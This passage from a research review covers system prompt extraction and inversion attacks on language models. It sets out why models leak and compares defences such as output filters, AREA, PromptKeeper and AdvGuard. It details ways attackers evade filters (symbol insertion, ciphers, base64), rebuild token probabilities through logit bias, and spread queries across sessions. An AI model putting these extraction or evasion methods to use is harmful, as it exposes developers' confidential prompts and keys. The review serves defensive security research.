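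The choice of measure adds to the uncertainty. Yang and colleagues generally used the average attention from the last layer, but some of the copying heads that Liang and colleagues found were as early as the fourth layer. If only a few heads matter, an average over a layer could miss them. A high attention weight also doesn't always mean a large influence, since a head can give a high weight to an unimportant token, such as the marker at the start of the text. Feucht and colleagues adjusted for this by multiplying each weight by the size of the token's value vector.

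AREA, a defence that Yang and colleagues built on this analysis, partly supports a causal role for attention. They trained a soft prompt, a short series of numerical vectors placed after the protective instruction, to increase the model's attention to that instruction, and the model leaked less. But they also trained the soft prompt to make the model answer extraction queries with a fixed refusal. To separate the two effects, they left out each kind of training in turn on Llama-3.1-8B.

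The defence was weaker without the attention training, and the model sometimes refused at first but followed the query later in its reply. The defence was weaker still without the refusal training. A soft prompt of random, untrained vectors did almost nothing. Attention to the instruction therefore seems to matter, though less than direct training to refuse. This test is indirect, because training the vectors can change other things in the model besides attention. A cleaner test would alter only the attention weights while the model wrote its reply, but Yang and colleagues do not report one.

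AREA also reduced leaks in models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the explanation may extend beyond small models. However, the detailed attention measurements cover only the three small models.

### Signals before the first token

Other researchers have studied hidden states instead of attention, some of them in much larger models. In *I've Decided to Leak*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined 212 public system prompts with the 44 extraction queries that Wang and colleagues wrote for *Raccoon*. For each pairing, they recorded whether the model ever leaked, including in translation or in code. They then trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, to predict the outcome from the state at the last token before the reply.

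The probe had an AUROC above 0.9 on all three models tested (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B), even for new prompts and new queries. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen leaking case higher than a randomly chosen non-leaking one, so guessing would give 0.5.

This result qualifies Yang and colleagues' conclusion that attention drift does not originate in the hidden states. They compared the vectors' average size, but vectors of equal size can point in different directions, and a linear probe can detect that difference. The two studies' measurements also came from different tokens. At the last token before the reply, earlier attention layers have combined information from the system prompt and the query, so the two results may reflect parts of one process.

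A model's hidden state does not fully determine whether it leaks. For each pairing, Dong and colleagues generated one reply by choosing the most likely token at each step and 16 more by random sampling. On each of the four models they tested this way, including GPT-4o, more than 1,400 of the 9,328 pairings leaked only in the sampled replies. The probe therefore detects a risk of leaking, but whether a particular pairing leaks often depends on chance.

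The evidence from the largest models comes from *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind the 2023 extraction queries. The researchers follow the user's message with a short sentence announcing that the model will now give its system prompt. They then read the probability the model assigns to each token in that sentence, and a very small neural network turns those probabilities into a risk score.

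The experiments covered 11 open models, from 8 billion parameters up to GLM-5.2 with 753 billion and Kimi-K3 with 2.8 trillion. When the system prompts and extraction queries were both new, the AUROC ranged from 0.944 to 0.991, with Kimi-K3 the highest. Using an unrelated sentence about a weekend trip instead of the announcement lowered the AUROC by 0.178 on average, so the announcement's meaning matters.

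However, the score separates extraction queries from ordinary questions, whether or not the model leaks. A model that recognised and refused every attack could produce the same result. The experiment shows that very large models process extraction queries differently from ordinary questions before they write anything, but it doesn't show that they leak in the way Yang and colleagues describe.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B directly. They averaged the hidden state just before the reply across attacks that leaked, then subtracted the same average for attacks that did not. Adding the resulting direction to the hidden state generally made replies contain more of the protected text, and subtracting it made them contain less. Without either change, replies to attacks contained 53% of the text on average.

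This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation, because the prompt and the query stayed the same while the leakage changed. But it comes from one small model and doesn't show what the direction represents. A model that leaks text is also complying with the user, so the direction could reflect a general readiness to do what the user asks rather than anything specific to secrecy. To find out, researchers would need to test whether the same change also weakens refusals unrelated to hidden text.

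## Trials of defences placed around the model

Most companies that build chatbots use a model someone else trained, so they can't change its weights or hidden states. They can still add protective text to the prompt, check replies before users see them, or look for suspicious patterns in users' messages. A company that runs the model itself can also replace the written prompt with numerical vectors.

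All these defences can make a chatbot less useful, for example by blocking ordinary questions. An attacker who knows how a defence works can also design queries to get around it, so low leak rates against older attacks are weak evidence that the defence will stop new ones.

### Instructions not to disclose

The simplest defence is a line in the system prompt telling the model not to reveal the prompt. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this worked far better on GPT-4 than on open models.

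*Just Ask* tested newer models using hidden prompts written by its developers. Each model ran with no protective instruction, with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt, and with a detailed instruction that described the attack strategies, how to recognise them and how to respond. The table shows the embedding similarity between the real prompt and the extracted text.

| Model | No instruction | Simple | Detailed |
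|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Mean | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple instruction lowered the mean by 6%, mostly because of Grok. Without Grok, the mean would have fallen only from 0.695 to 0.674. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with it, but the difference of 0.016 is smaller than the usual variation between runs in the paper's other experiments.

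The detailed instruction lowered the mean score by 18%. *Just Ask* concludes that attackers can still extract substantial information, because every score stayed above 0.5. But 0.5 has no special meaning on this scale, and the prompt-inversion method, which produces only guesses, scored 0.673 on a different prompt. The text extracted despite the detailed instruction may therefore be little more than a description of what the chatbot does.

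The test also favoured the detailed instruction because it listed the attacker's own strategies, while the attacker had no advance knowledge of the defence. An attacker using a strategy missing from the list might do better.

The position of the instruction can also matter. Das and colleagues found that with a single safety instruction, Gemma-2 leaked 65% to 75% of prompts, while Falcon-3 leaked 1% to 79% depending on the set of prompts. These figures are suspiciously identical for all three types of query. With safety instructions both before and after the system prompt, Falcon-3 leaked at most 6%, but Gemma-2 still leaked 19% to 68%.

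Nayan and colleagues tested a similar defence, placing the instructions before and after the user's message, against the automated attacks PLeak and LeakAgent. On Qwen 2.5, it reduced the share of prompts recovered exactly only from 95% to 90% for PLeak and from 95% to 93% for LeakAgent. Reminders that stop handwritten requests can evidently fail against queries optimised by a program.

Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, rewrite each system prompt once before use. They report that small changes in wording and structure significantly reduced leaks in response to requests for unusual formats, even without rules about those formats. The same model also judged whether the prompts had leaked, so an independent judge would make the result more convincing.

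### Filters that compare words

An output filter compares each reply with the protected text and blocks any that overlap with it. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that returned an empty reply whenever the model's answer shared five consecutive words with the prompt. The success rate of their original queries fell to 0% on Vicuna 1.5 (13B), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

They then adapted the attack to the filter. Some of the new queries asked the model to put symbols between words, which the attacker could remove afterwards. Others asked it to use a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The table gives the share of prompts the attack recovered with token recall of at least 90% despite the filter.

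| Model | Brief task descriptions | ShareGPT messages | Role descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna 1.3, 33B | 34.8% | 24.4% | 46.4% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.0% |

To see why the filter worked worse on abler models, let p be the prompt and T any change to the text that the attacker can reverse. The attacker asks the model for T(p). If T(p) and p have no five consecutive words in common, the filter lets the reply through, and the attacker undoes the change:

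T⁻¹(T(p)) = p

This attack works only if the model can apply the transformation T accurately to the whole prompt. Alpaca-7B could not, which made the filter look effective. The two larger models could insert symbols, although none of the three could apply the cipher well. GPT-4 can also write base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. Each new skill a model gains gives the attacker another possible T, and the filter's designer has to anticipate all of them.

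Zhang and colleagues conclude that no filter is likely to prevent extraction as models improve. This is convincing for filters that match words, but less so for filters that are themselves language models, which may recognise an encoded or translated prompt. OpenAI used a second copy of GPT-5-Mini-R to monitor the model, which halved the share of human attackers' attempts that succeeded.

Word matching also misses paraphrases. The earlier paraphrase of the library's prompt shares no five consecutive words with the original. But the filter would block a good answer to a reader who asked how to complain, because "Send all complaints to Mrs Penrose" is in the prompt. It would block good answers more often if it also covered retrieved documents, since the application fetches them for the model to use in its answers.

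Das and colleagues tested a filter that blocked replies containing the whole prompt or a long enough run of its words. The filter kept leak rates below 8% in all but three of their 45 combinations of model, prompt set and query. The three exceptions, at 15%, 21% and 32%, all involved a set of very short prompts, perhaps because a short prompt contains fewer long runs of words to match. None of the queries asked the model to disguise its reply, so the low rates apply to attackers who don't know about the filter.

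### A statistical test of the reply

Another weakness of a filter that returns an empty reply is that the attacker can tell it blocked something. Some winners of the 2024 SaTML contest used this signal to check their guesses. *PromptKeeper* (2024) describes a defence that tries to avoid giving it.

PromptKeeper models how replies differ with and without the system prompt. It calculates each new reply's average token log-probability and compares it with the values for harmless replies. If the difference is large enough, it discards the reply and generates another from a dummy prompt, which has the same structure as the real one but contains only general instructions. The attacker then receives an ordinary-looking answer instead of an obvious refusal.

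The method's drawback is false alarms. If the test wrongly flags a reply about library loans, the user gets an answer from a model that hasn't seen the library's rules. *PromptKeeper* reports that the method protects the prompt while still following the developer's instructions, but a later comparison found a much larger loss of usefulness.

### Replacing the written prompt

Yang and colleagues tested seven existing defences and their own, AREA, on three small open models. Besides extraction queries, their benchmark, LeakBench, includes about 100 harmless questions for each system prompt. GPT-4.1 rated how much of the prompt each reply to an attack revealed, and how useful the replies to harmless questions were.

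Four of the defences change only the wording of the prompt:

- Random insertion adds rare or irrelevant words around the prompt to make it less familiar to the model.
- A repeated prefix puts a long, meaningless repetition before the prompt.
- A fake prompt gives attackers a decoy to extract.
- Local lookup tells the model to refer only to short stretches of text.

Two other defences remove the written prompt from the context window. PromptObfuscation, by Pape and colleagues, searches for a soft prompt that can't be read as text but makes the model behave as if it had the original. SysVec, by Cao and colleagues, adds vectors to the model's middle-layer hidden states. AREA keeps the written prompt and a protective instruction, then adds eight trained vectors to counter attention drift.

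The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Ratings run from 1 to 10, and "consistency" measures how closely a reply to a harmless question matches the undefended model's reply.

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) | Consistency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective instruction only | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| Random insertion | 6.02 | 7.13 | 6.88 |
| Repeated prefix | 5.63 | 7.42 | 7.03 |
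| Fake prompt | 6.20 | 7.21 | 6.59 |
| Local lookup | 7.09 | 7.59 | 6.66 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

The wording defences left the chatbot useful, but it still leaked heavily. The published comparison doesn't include a model without a defence, so we can't tell whether the defences reduced leakage or by how much.

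PromptKeeper did little better than the wording defences on this model. On Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, it reduced leakage to about 2.5, but usefulness fell to 4.0 and 4.5. Yang and colleagues attribute this fall to false alarms. Harmless replies under an open-ended prompt vary widely, which makes it hard to distinguish an unusual reply from a leak with the test.

PromptObfuscation and SysVec almost eliminated leakage, because a model can't copy text that isn't in its context window. But the vectors that replace the text have to learn its content from a limited set of example questions and answers. If none of the examples involved a complaint, the library's chatbot might never learn about Mrs Penrose. In this comparison, PromptObfuscation learned from TruthfulQA, a set of general questions, so examples from each application's own subject might have preserved more of the content.

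The loss was largest for complicated prompts. When Yang and colleagues built three working agents, PromptObfuscation preserved the behaviour of one that played a character. It did much worse on an agent with many detailed rules, and was unreliable on one that retrieved documents. With AREA, all three agents worked about as well as they did without a defence.

Yang and colleagues also argue mathematically that replacing a prompt requires more capacity than adding to it. Suppose that k vectors of d numbers have to reproduce the distinct behaviour of every prompt in a set S. Each number lies between −R and R, and numbers closer together than η count as the same. Then

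k × d ≥ log |S| ÷ log(2R ÷ η)

This requirement is too easy to meet to explain the poor results. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, or about 17 bits per token, so there are roughly 2¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Eight vectors for this model contain 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers. Even if each number had only two distinguishable values, there would be enough combinations to give every one of those prompts its own. The harder problem is probably finding the right numbers from a few hundred examples.

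AREA avoids this problem by leaving the written prompt in place. Besides the attention and refusal training, it trains the model to keep its answers to harmless questions unchanged. Without this third part, the model produced incoherent text. Training takes about 9 minutes per prompt, compared with 26 to 39 minutes for the two replacement methods on the Llama models.

All three methods need access to the model's internals and separate training for each prompt. A small company that accesses a commercial model through an API can't use them in this form unless the provider offers them. ProxyPrompt, which Zhuang and colleagues proposed in 2025, also replaces the original prompt with an optimised substitute, but LeakBench does not include it.

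### AREA against attackers who know about it

Yang and colleagues also wrote queries aimed at AREA. Some resembled its protective instruction, and others were meant to distract the model with a long harmless passage. With AREA, the average leakage ratings for the four types of query were between 1.0 and 1.3, compared with 6.1 to 7.5 without a defence.

In the next test, a language model repeatedly revised its queries using only the target's replies. Leakage from AREA rose slightly over the rounds. PromptObfuscation and SysVec leaked less under the same attack, but the comparison did not include queries designed to exploit their weaknesses.

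In the hardest test, the researchers selected the attacker's best queries by comparing the replies with the real prompt. The embedding similarity between the extracted text and the prompt rose to about 0.67 after 90 rounds, and the replies contained paraphrases of the prompt. This result is an upper limit for the attack, because a real attacker couldn't check replies against the prompt. But the attacking model wrote the successful queries without seeing the prompt, so AREA's better results in the earlier test depended partly on the attacker failing to identify which queries had worked.

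AREA resisted this attack better when the researchers gave less weight to preserving harmless answers during training, so developers can gain protection by giving up some usefulness. Even at its usual setting, AREA was slightly less useful than a plain protective instruction on all three models.

### Watching the sequence of queries

Defences can also screen messages before they reach the model. Prompt-injection detectors can be used for this, but many extraction queries look like harmless requests to repeat or summarise something. The detector DataSentinel caught only 38.3% of the extraction queries in LeakBench. Another, PromptGuard 2, caught about 35% of LeakAgent's queries in tests by Nayan and colleagues.

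Their own system, AdvGuard, looks for patterns across a whole session:

1. A classifier blocks any message that it rates as a likely extraction query.
2. AdvGuard computes an embedding of each remaining message and links it to the most similar earlier message, if the two are close enough.
3. Once a group of linked messages reaches 30, a statistical test checks whether its total similarity is unusually high.
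4. If it is, a small neural network examines the pattern of links. If the network classifies the group as an extraction attempt, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

Each message links to at most one earlier message, so a group of 30 has 29 links. If an attacker sent 30 rewordings with a similarity of 0.8 along each link, the group's total similarity would be 29 × 0.8 = 23.2. A question and a single follow-up would have a total of at most 1. The neural network is meant for cases in between, such as someone who asks for many revisions of the same essay.

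Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard and four other defences against PLeak and LeakAgent on GPT-2, Falcon 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. AdvGuard cut exact-match leakage from 0.73–0.95 to 0.00–0.01. The table shows AdvGuard's weakest result, which was against LeakAgent on Qwen 2.5. A substring match counts any reply that contains the whole prompt, even with other text around it.

| Defence | Exact match | Substring match | Embedding similarity |
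|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Instructions around the user's message | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Output filter | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| PromptObfuscation | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| PromptKeeper | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| AdvGuard | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Slightly less text leaked with PromptKeeper than with AdvGuard here, but PromptKeeper needs access to the system prompt and the model's token probabilities. AdvGuard needs only the users' messages, so a developer can add it to a commercial model. It takes about 33 milliseconds per message, which most users wouldn't notice.

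False alarms are a bigger problem. In the main tests, AdvGuard wrongly flagged between 0% and 3.4% of harmless messages, depending on the dataset. At 3.4%, 100,000 harmless messages would produce 3,400 false alarms. If those messages came with 100 extraction queries and AdvGuard caught them all, 97% of its 3,500 alarms would be wrong. The tests had one extraction query for every nine harmless messages, probably a far higher share than most products receive. At that ratio, only about 23% of the alarms would be wrong.

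When the classifier raises an alarm, it blocks one message and the user can try again. An alarm from the neural network ends the session, so someone revising a long document could lose access to the conversation.

Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who use several accounts or separate sessions, and attacks that arrive through retrieved documents or tools. Excluding separate sessions is a serious limitation. Zhang and colleagues' 2023 attack assumed that each query started a new conversation. If an application treated each new conversation as a separate session, no group would reach 30 messages. The AdvGuard tests sent those same queries within one session.

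An attacker who needs only a few messages also faces only AdvGuard's classifier. The classifier caught at least 95% of extraction queries in one set of tests but only 69% in another, where the harmless messages came from real conversations. If it catches 69% and the outcomes are independent, an attacker who sends five different queries has an 84% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.69⁵). The model might still refuse that query.

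PLeak and LeakAgent could respond to AdvGuard's refusals, but neither was designed to evade AdvGuard. Nayan and colleagues argue that spreading an attack over several identities, or rewording every query, would make the attack slower and more expensive. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Whether prompts should be secret

Some researchers think developers should stop relying on secrecy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that "prompts are not secrets", and *Just Ask* states that keeping them secret is impossible with current technology. PromptObfuscation and SysVec cast some doubt on that claim because they remove the prompt text itself, but so far they have made chatbots much less useful.

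Keeping passwords and keys out of the prompt, as OWASP advises, doesn't have to make a chatbot less useful. In the travel planner that leaked its mapping key, the model could have generated a route request without the key, and ordinary code could have added the key before sending the request to the mapping service.

Publishing the rest of the prompt has benefits too. Users can see which rules a chatbot is supposed to follow, and researchers can check whether it follows them. The developer can also let the model answer harmless questions about its instructions. Models trained to protect their instructions sometimes refuse such questions. Anthropic and xAI already publish some of their prompts, and *Just Ask* treats Grok's willingness to reveal its instructions as a deliberate choice instead of a vulnerability.

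A leaked prompt can help attackers plan their next step, which gives developers a reason for confidentiality besides preventing copying. *Just Ask* gives the example of a model that answers sensitive questions in more detail in an educational context. An attacker who knows this can claim to be a teacher. Sahu and colleagues note that some prompts contain hidden codes for detecting prompt injection, which stop being useful once attackers know them.

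In some cases, a leak could have led to something worse. Yang and colleagues cite a vulnerability in Windsurf, a coding agent, that let attackers use details from its prompt to steal configuration files through a tool that reads web addresses. But the tool also lacked adequate protection, and fixing that would have stopped the theft even if the prompt had been public. Keeping the prompt secret may slow such an attack, but it's a poor substitute for restricting the tool.

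The concern about copying is harder to answer, because publishing a prompt lets anyone copy it. A company whose product depends on the prompt's wording has good reason to use an imperfect defence if it deters enough people. A library whose prompt contains ordinary lending rules has much less to protect, and could reasonably reject a defence that wrongly blocks even a few readers.

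## Recovering hidden text that the model never repeats

An attacker can infer a hidden prompt's instructions from the model's replies, even if the replies never repeat its words, because a useful prompt has to change the replies. Researchers call this language model inversion. Most defences against extraction try to keep the prompt's words out of the replies. Output filters that look for copied text do little against inversion, since the replies are ordinary answers.

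### What the answers give away

Suppose an attacker knows that the library's chatbot has one of two prompts. Prompt A includes an instruction to suggest e-books when a novel is out on loan, and prompt B doesn't. With prompt A, 80% of answers about unavailable novels mention e-books, and with prompt B, 20% do. Each answer that mentions e-books is therefore four times as likely under A and multiplies the odds of A by four. If the attacker starts at even odds and the first three answers all mention e-books, the odds of A reach 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

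*Don't Change My View* (2025) describes Prompt Detective, a method by Levin and colleagues that applies this idea to real text. The method asks a model the same questions several times under each of two prompts and compares the average embeddings of the two groups of answers. It then shuffles the answers between the groups many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. This can show that a service's prompt differs from a known one, but it can't reconstruct an unknown prompt.

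To reconstruct one, the attacker has to choose among vastly more than two candidates. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) gives a simple lower limit on the work involved:

number of answers ≥ H ÷ L

H is the attacker's uncertainty about the hidden text in bits, and L is the most information an answer conveys about it on average. Telling prompts A and B apart takes one bit, and each answer about e-books conveys about 0.28 bits, so it takes at least four answers on average. A 200-token prompt with a perplexity of 20 contains about 860 bits (200 × log₂ 20). At ten bits per answer, recovering it would take at least 86 answers, while a single verbatim leak conveys all 860 bits. Answers cannot reveal a line in the prompt that never affects them.

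How much text leaks depends on what the service shows its users. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) measured this on seven models with three kinds of attack, including system prompt extraction. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw the model's scores for possible tokens, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning. The extraction attacks asked for the prompt directly, so these numbers don't apply to inversion, but they show how much extra output can help an attacker.

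Kaneko and Baldwin also propose a minimum number of queries, log₂(1/ε) ÷ I, where ε is the acceptable error rate and I is the information per query. This can't be a strict minimum, because one clear answer to a yes-or-no question conveys one bit and leaves no error, yet the formula gives a minimum of about seven queries for an error rate of 1%.

### Recovery from token probabilities

The model's internal states preserve the hidden text exactly. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different inputs lead to different internal states, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact input from those states. Ordinary customers can't see these states, but some services return the probabilities that the model computes from them.

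Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, were the first to recover prompts from these probabilities. Their method has four steps:

1. Give Llama-2 7B about 2.3 million known prompts, and record the probability it assigns to each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary as the next token.
2. Cut each list of 32,000 log-probabilities into 42 pieces and feed them to T5, a much smaller language model, in place of words.
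3. Train T5 to write the prompt that produced the numbers.
4. Record the same numbers for a hidden prompt, and let the trained T5 write its guess.

This works because a list of probabilities contains far more information than the one token the model outputs. When Morris and colleagues replaced a word early in a text with a synonym, the probabilities much later in the text still changed slightly. Much of the difference was in very unlikely tokens, which almost never appear in a reply.

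The method exactly recovered 27% of new prompts of up to 64 tokens. Its token-level F1 score, which combines the share of guessed tokens that appear in the prompt with the share of prompt tokens that appear in the guess, was 78 out of 100. On Llama-2 Chat, it recovered 23% exactly. The guesses often had the right structure but the wrong names. For example, the method reconstructed a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as the same question about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

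Direct requests did better on the original Llama-2, where the best of 20 extraction queries recovered 36.5% of prompts exactly. None of the 20 recovered a prompt exactly from Llama-2 Chat, which had instructions to keep the prompt secret. But Llama-2 Chat leaked most prompts in the 2023 tests by Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, so the lack of exact recoveries is probably due as much to the secrecy instructions and the exact-match requirement as to the model.

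The inverter also performed much worse on prompts and models that differed from those used in its training. On two sets of unfamiliar prompts, it recovered only 6% to 11% exactly. Its F1 score fell from 78 to 55 when using probabilities from the 13B version of Llama-2 instead of the 7B version.

Few commercial services return the whole list of probabilities. Morris and colleagues showed that an attacker can rebuild it if the service offers logit bias, a setting that makes a chosen token more likely. For each token, the attacker searches for the smallest boost that makes it the model's first choice. The size of that boost shows how far the token was behind the original first choice. Doing this for 32,000 tokens at 16 bits of precision would take about half a million queries.

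### The 2025 improvement

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found that most of that list is redundant. The model computes all its token probabilities from one hidden state h, which has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. For any token i and a fixed reference token r,

log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

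where the vectors w are part of the model and never change. If h has D numbers, about D of these differences contain all the information in the full list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that cuts the number of probabilities from 100,277 to an estimated 4,600.

The saving let them read the probabilities at many steps of the reply instead of only the first. Later steps help because models tend to echo their prompts. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable around when "fear" appeared in the reply. With 64 steps, the method recovered 51% of prompts exactly from Llama-2 Chat, more than twice the earlier rate. It needs about 4,100 values per step for that model, or about 262,000 per prompt, which is more than the 2023 method needed.

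System prompts remained much harder to recover. F1 scores were 38 on role descriptions and 34 on prompts from the GPT Store, rising to 51 and 44 after further training on 50 examples of each. The attack was also less effective on Llama 3 than on Llama-2 Chat, recovering at most 33% of Llama 3's ordinary prompts exactly. Providers can block this attack by removing logit bias. Nazir and colleagues report that by 2025 some had deprecated it but not eliminated it.

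### Recovery from ordinary answers

Morris and colleagues concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return text without probabilities and to make the model always pick its most likely token. Restricting the output to text turned out not to be enough. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, presented output2prompt, which needs only text. (*Just Ask* used it as the prompt-inversion baseline for JustAsk.)

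To recover a system prompt, output2prompt sends the chatbot four harmless requests: for 16 short descriptions of itself, 16 questions a user might ask it, 16 situations in which it would be useful, and 16 comparisons with ChatGPT. A trained T5 model takes the 64 results and generates a prompt that could have produced them. Its training data came from 25,000 system prompts that GPT-3.5 generated from the names and descriptions of real GPTs.

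The table gives results without further training on each type of prompt. For the last column, GPT-4o judged whether the real and recovered prompts were likely to produce similar outputs.

| Hidden prompts | Token F1 | Embedding similarity | Judged similar in function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic GPT prompts | 73.8 | 0.98 | 99.0% |
| Role descriptions | 28.8 | 0.84 | 77.2% |
| Real GPT prompts | 37.6 | 0.90 | 65.5% |

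The synthetic prompts resemble the training data, so the bottom row is the best guide to real products, although it covers only 29 prompts. An F1 score of 38 indicates little copying, since any two long English prompts share words such as "you" and "the". GPT-4o compared the prompts without running them, so the last column shows its predictions of whether they would function similarly. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov acknowledge that these judgments are noisy. Further training on role descriptions raised the F1 score to 48 but lowered the share judged similar to 55%.

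The recovered prompts also tend to be about 200 tokens long, like those in the training data, so output2prompt condenses longer prompts. It can miss worked examples in the prompt and any instruction that the questions don't trigger. The paper describes a hypothetical chatbot that acts as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", then becomes a technology forecaster. An attacker who doesn't know the keyword would recover only the historian instructions.

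The gap between recovering a prompt's wording and recovering its meaning is even wider in Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*. Their method uses the target model to write the guess, so it needs the model's weights. From eight answers per prompt, it recovered 0.4% of synthetic system prompts exactly, while GPT-4o judged 94.2% of its guesses similar to the original. Exact recovery is difficult partly because different prompts can have the same answer. Ye and colleagues give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both equal 2.

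Other researchers have reduced the number of answers needed. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) uses five answers and no training. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) uses one answer, fed to a model trained to predict text backwards. It reports an "exact" score of 65 on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with prompts of 25 to 30 tokens. This score can't be the percentage of prompts recovered word for word, because the average F1 score would then be at least 65, and it is 64. On answers from Llama-2 7B, the F1 score fell to 12.

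### Copying a prompt from one example

*PRSA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) presents an attack designed to copy what a prompt does without recovering its text. The attack starts from a single input and its output, which is often all that a prompt marketplace shows before a sale.

A language model asked to guess a prompt from one example tends to overlook features such as tone or structure, and to include details that came from the user. PRSA first uses about 50 public prompts from the same category, such as email or travel, to learn which features the model usually misses. It then tells the model to pay attention to those features in the target's output. Finally, it removes words tied to the example, so that a prompt for advertising any product doesn't become one for advertising mobile phones.

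The researchers bought 360 prompts from the marketplace PromptBase to check their copies against the originals. PRSA succeeded on 46% of the prompts written for GPT-4 and 32% of those for GPT-3.5, compared with at most 18% and 8% for earlier methods. Each success cost between 1.3% and 12.3% of the average price of a prompt.

They also attacked 100 popular GPTs that reportedly had instructions against leaking. PRSA succeeded on 52, output2prompt on 39 and PLeak, which tries to extract the text directly, on 31. In a maths GPT with over a million conversations, PRSA uncovered a hidden feature that displays a story in text art when the user enters the number 4 in calculator mode. The developer confirmed the finding, so inversion can sometimes recover unusual instructions as well as general ones.

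A copy counted as a success if its answers were similar enough to the original's in meaning, grammar and structure. The researchers used only two test inputs per prompt, so a copy could pass and still behave differently on other inputs. But an attacker can run the same check without knowing the real prompt, by comparing the copy's answers with the product's.

### Compared with direct extraction

| Method | What the attacker needs for each prompt | Result |
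|---|---|---|
| Handwritten extraction queries (2023) | Up to 15 replies from GPT-4 | At least 90% of the tokens for 86% of undefended prompts |
| Probabilities at one step (2023) | 32,000 probabilities | 23% of short prompts exact on Llama-2 Chat |
| Probabilities at 64 steps (2025) | About 262,000 probabilities | 51% of short prompts exact on Llama-2 Chat; F1 of 34 to 38 on system prompts |
| output2prompt | 64 short outputs from four questions | F1 of 38 on real GPT prompts; 66% judged similar in function |
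| PRSA | One input and its output | Similar answers for 52% of protected GPTs |

The tests used different prompts and models, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. Still, when direct extraction works, it copies the wording much more accurately than inversion does, and it doesn't need a trained inverter or access to probabilities. In the LeakAgent tests, handwritten queries did much better than PLeak on newer models, so PRSA's lead over PLeak doesn't show that inversion is the better choice against real products.

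### When inversion matters

Inversion is most useful where direct extraction is impossible or likely to fail. For example, buyers on a marketplace that displays one sample output have no chatbot to question, and some assistants accept only a fixed list of questions. Inversion is also harder to notice, because a system that detects suspicious messages, such as AdvGuard, would be unlikely to flag four ordinary questions.

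A working imitation may be enough for someone who wants to copy a product, and they can improve it by collecting more answers and correcting the copy wherever it differs. Inversion is a poor way to steal a password or key that has no effect on the answers, and it can't reliably recover exact wording or rules that apply only in rare cases. None of these studies tried to recover retrieved documents or stored memories.

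Defences against inversion have to change the answers. Yang, Li and colleagues found that obscuring half the output lowered the copies' similarity scores by more than 20%, but the text became hard to read once they obscured more than 30%. They suggest soft prompts as a more practical defence. But if a soft prompt produces the same answers as the original prompt, those answers contain the same information, and an attacker can imitate them just as well.
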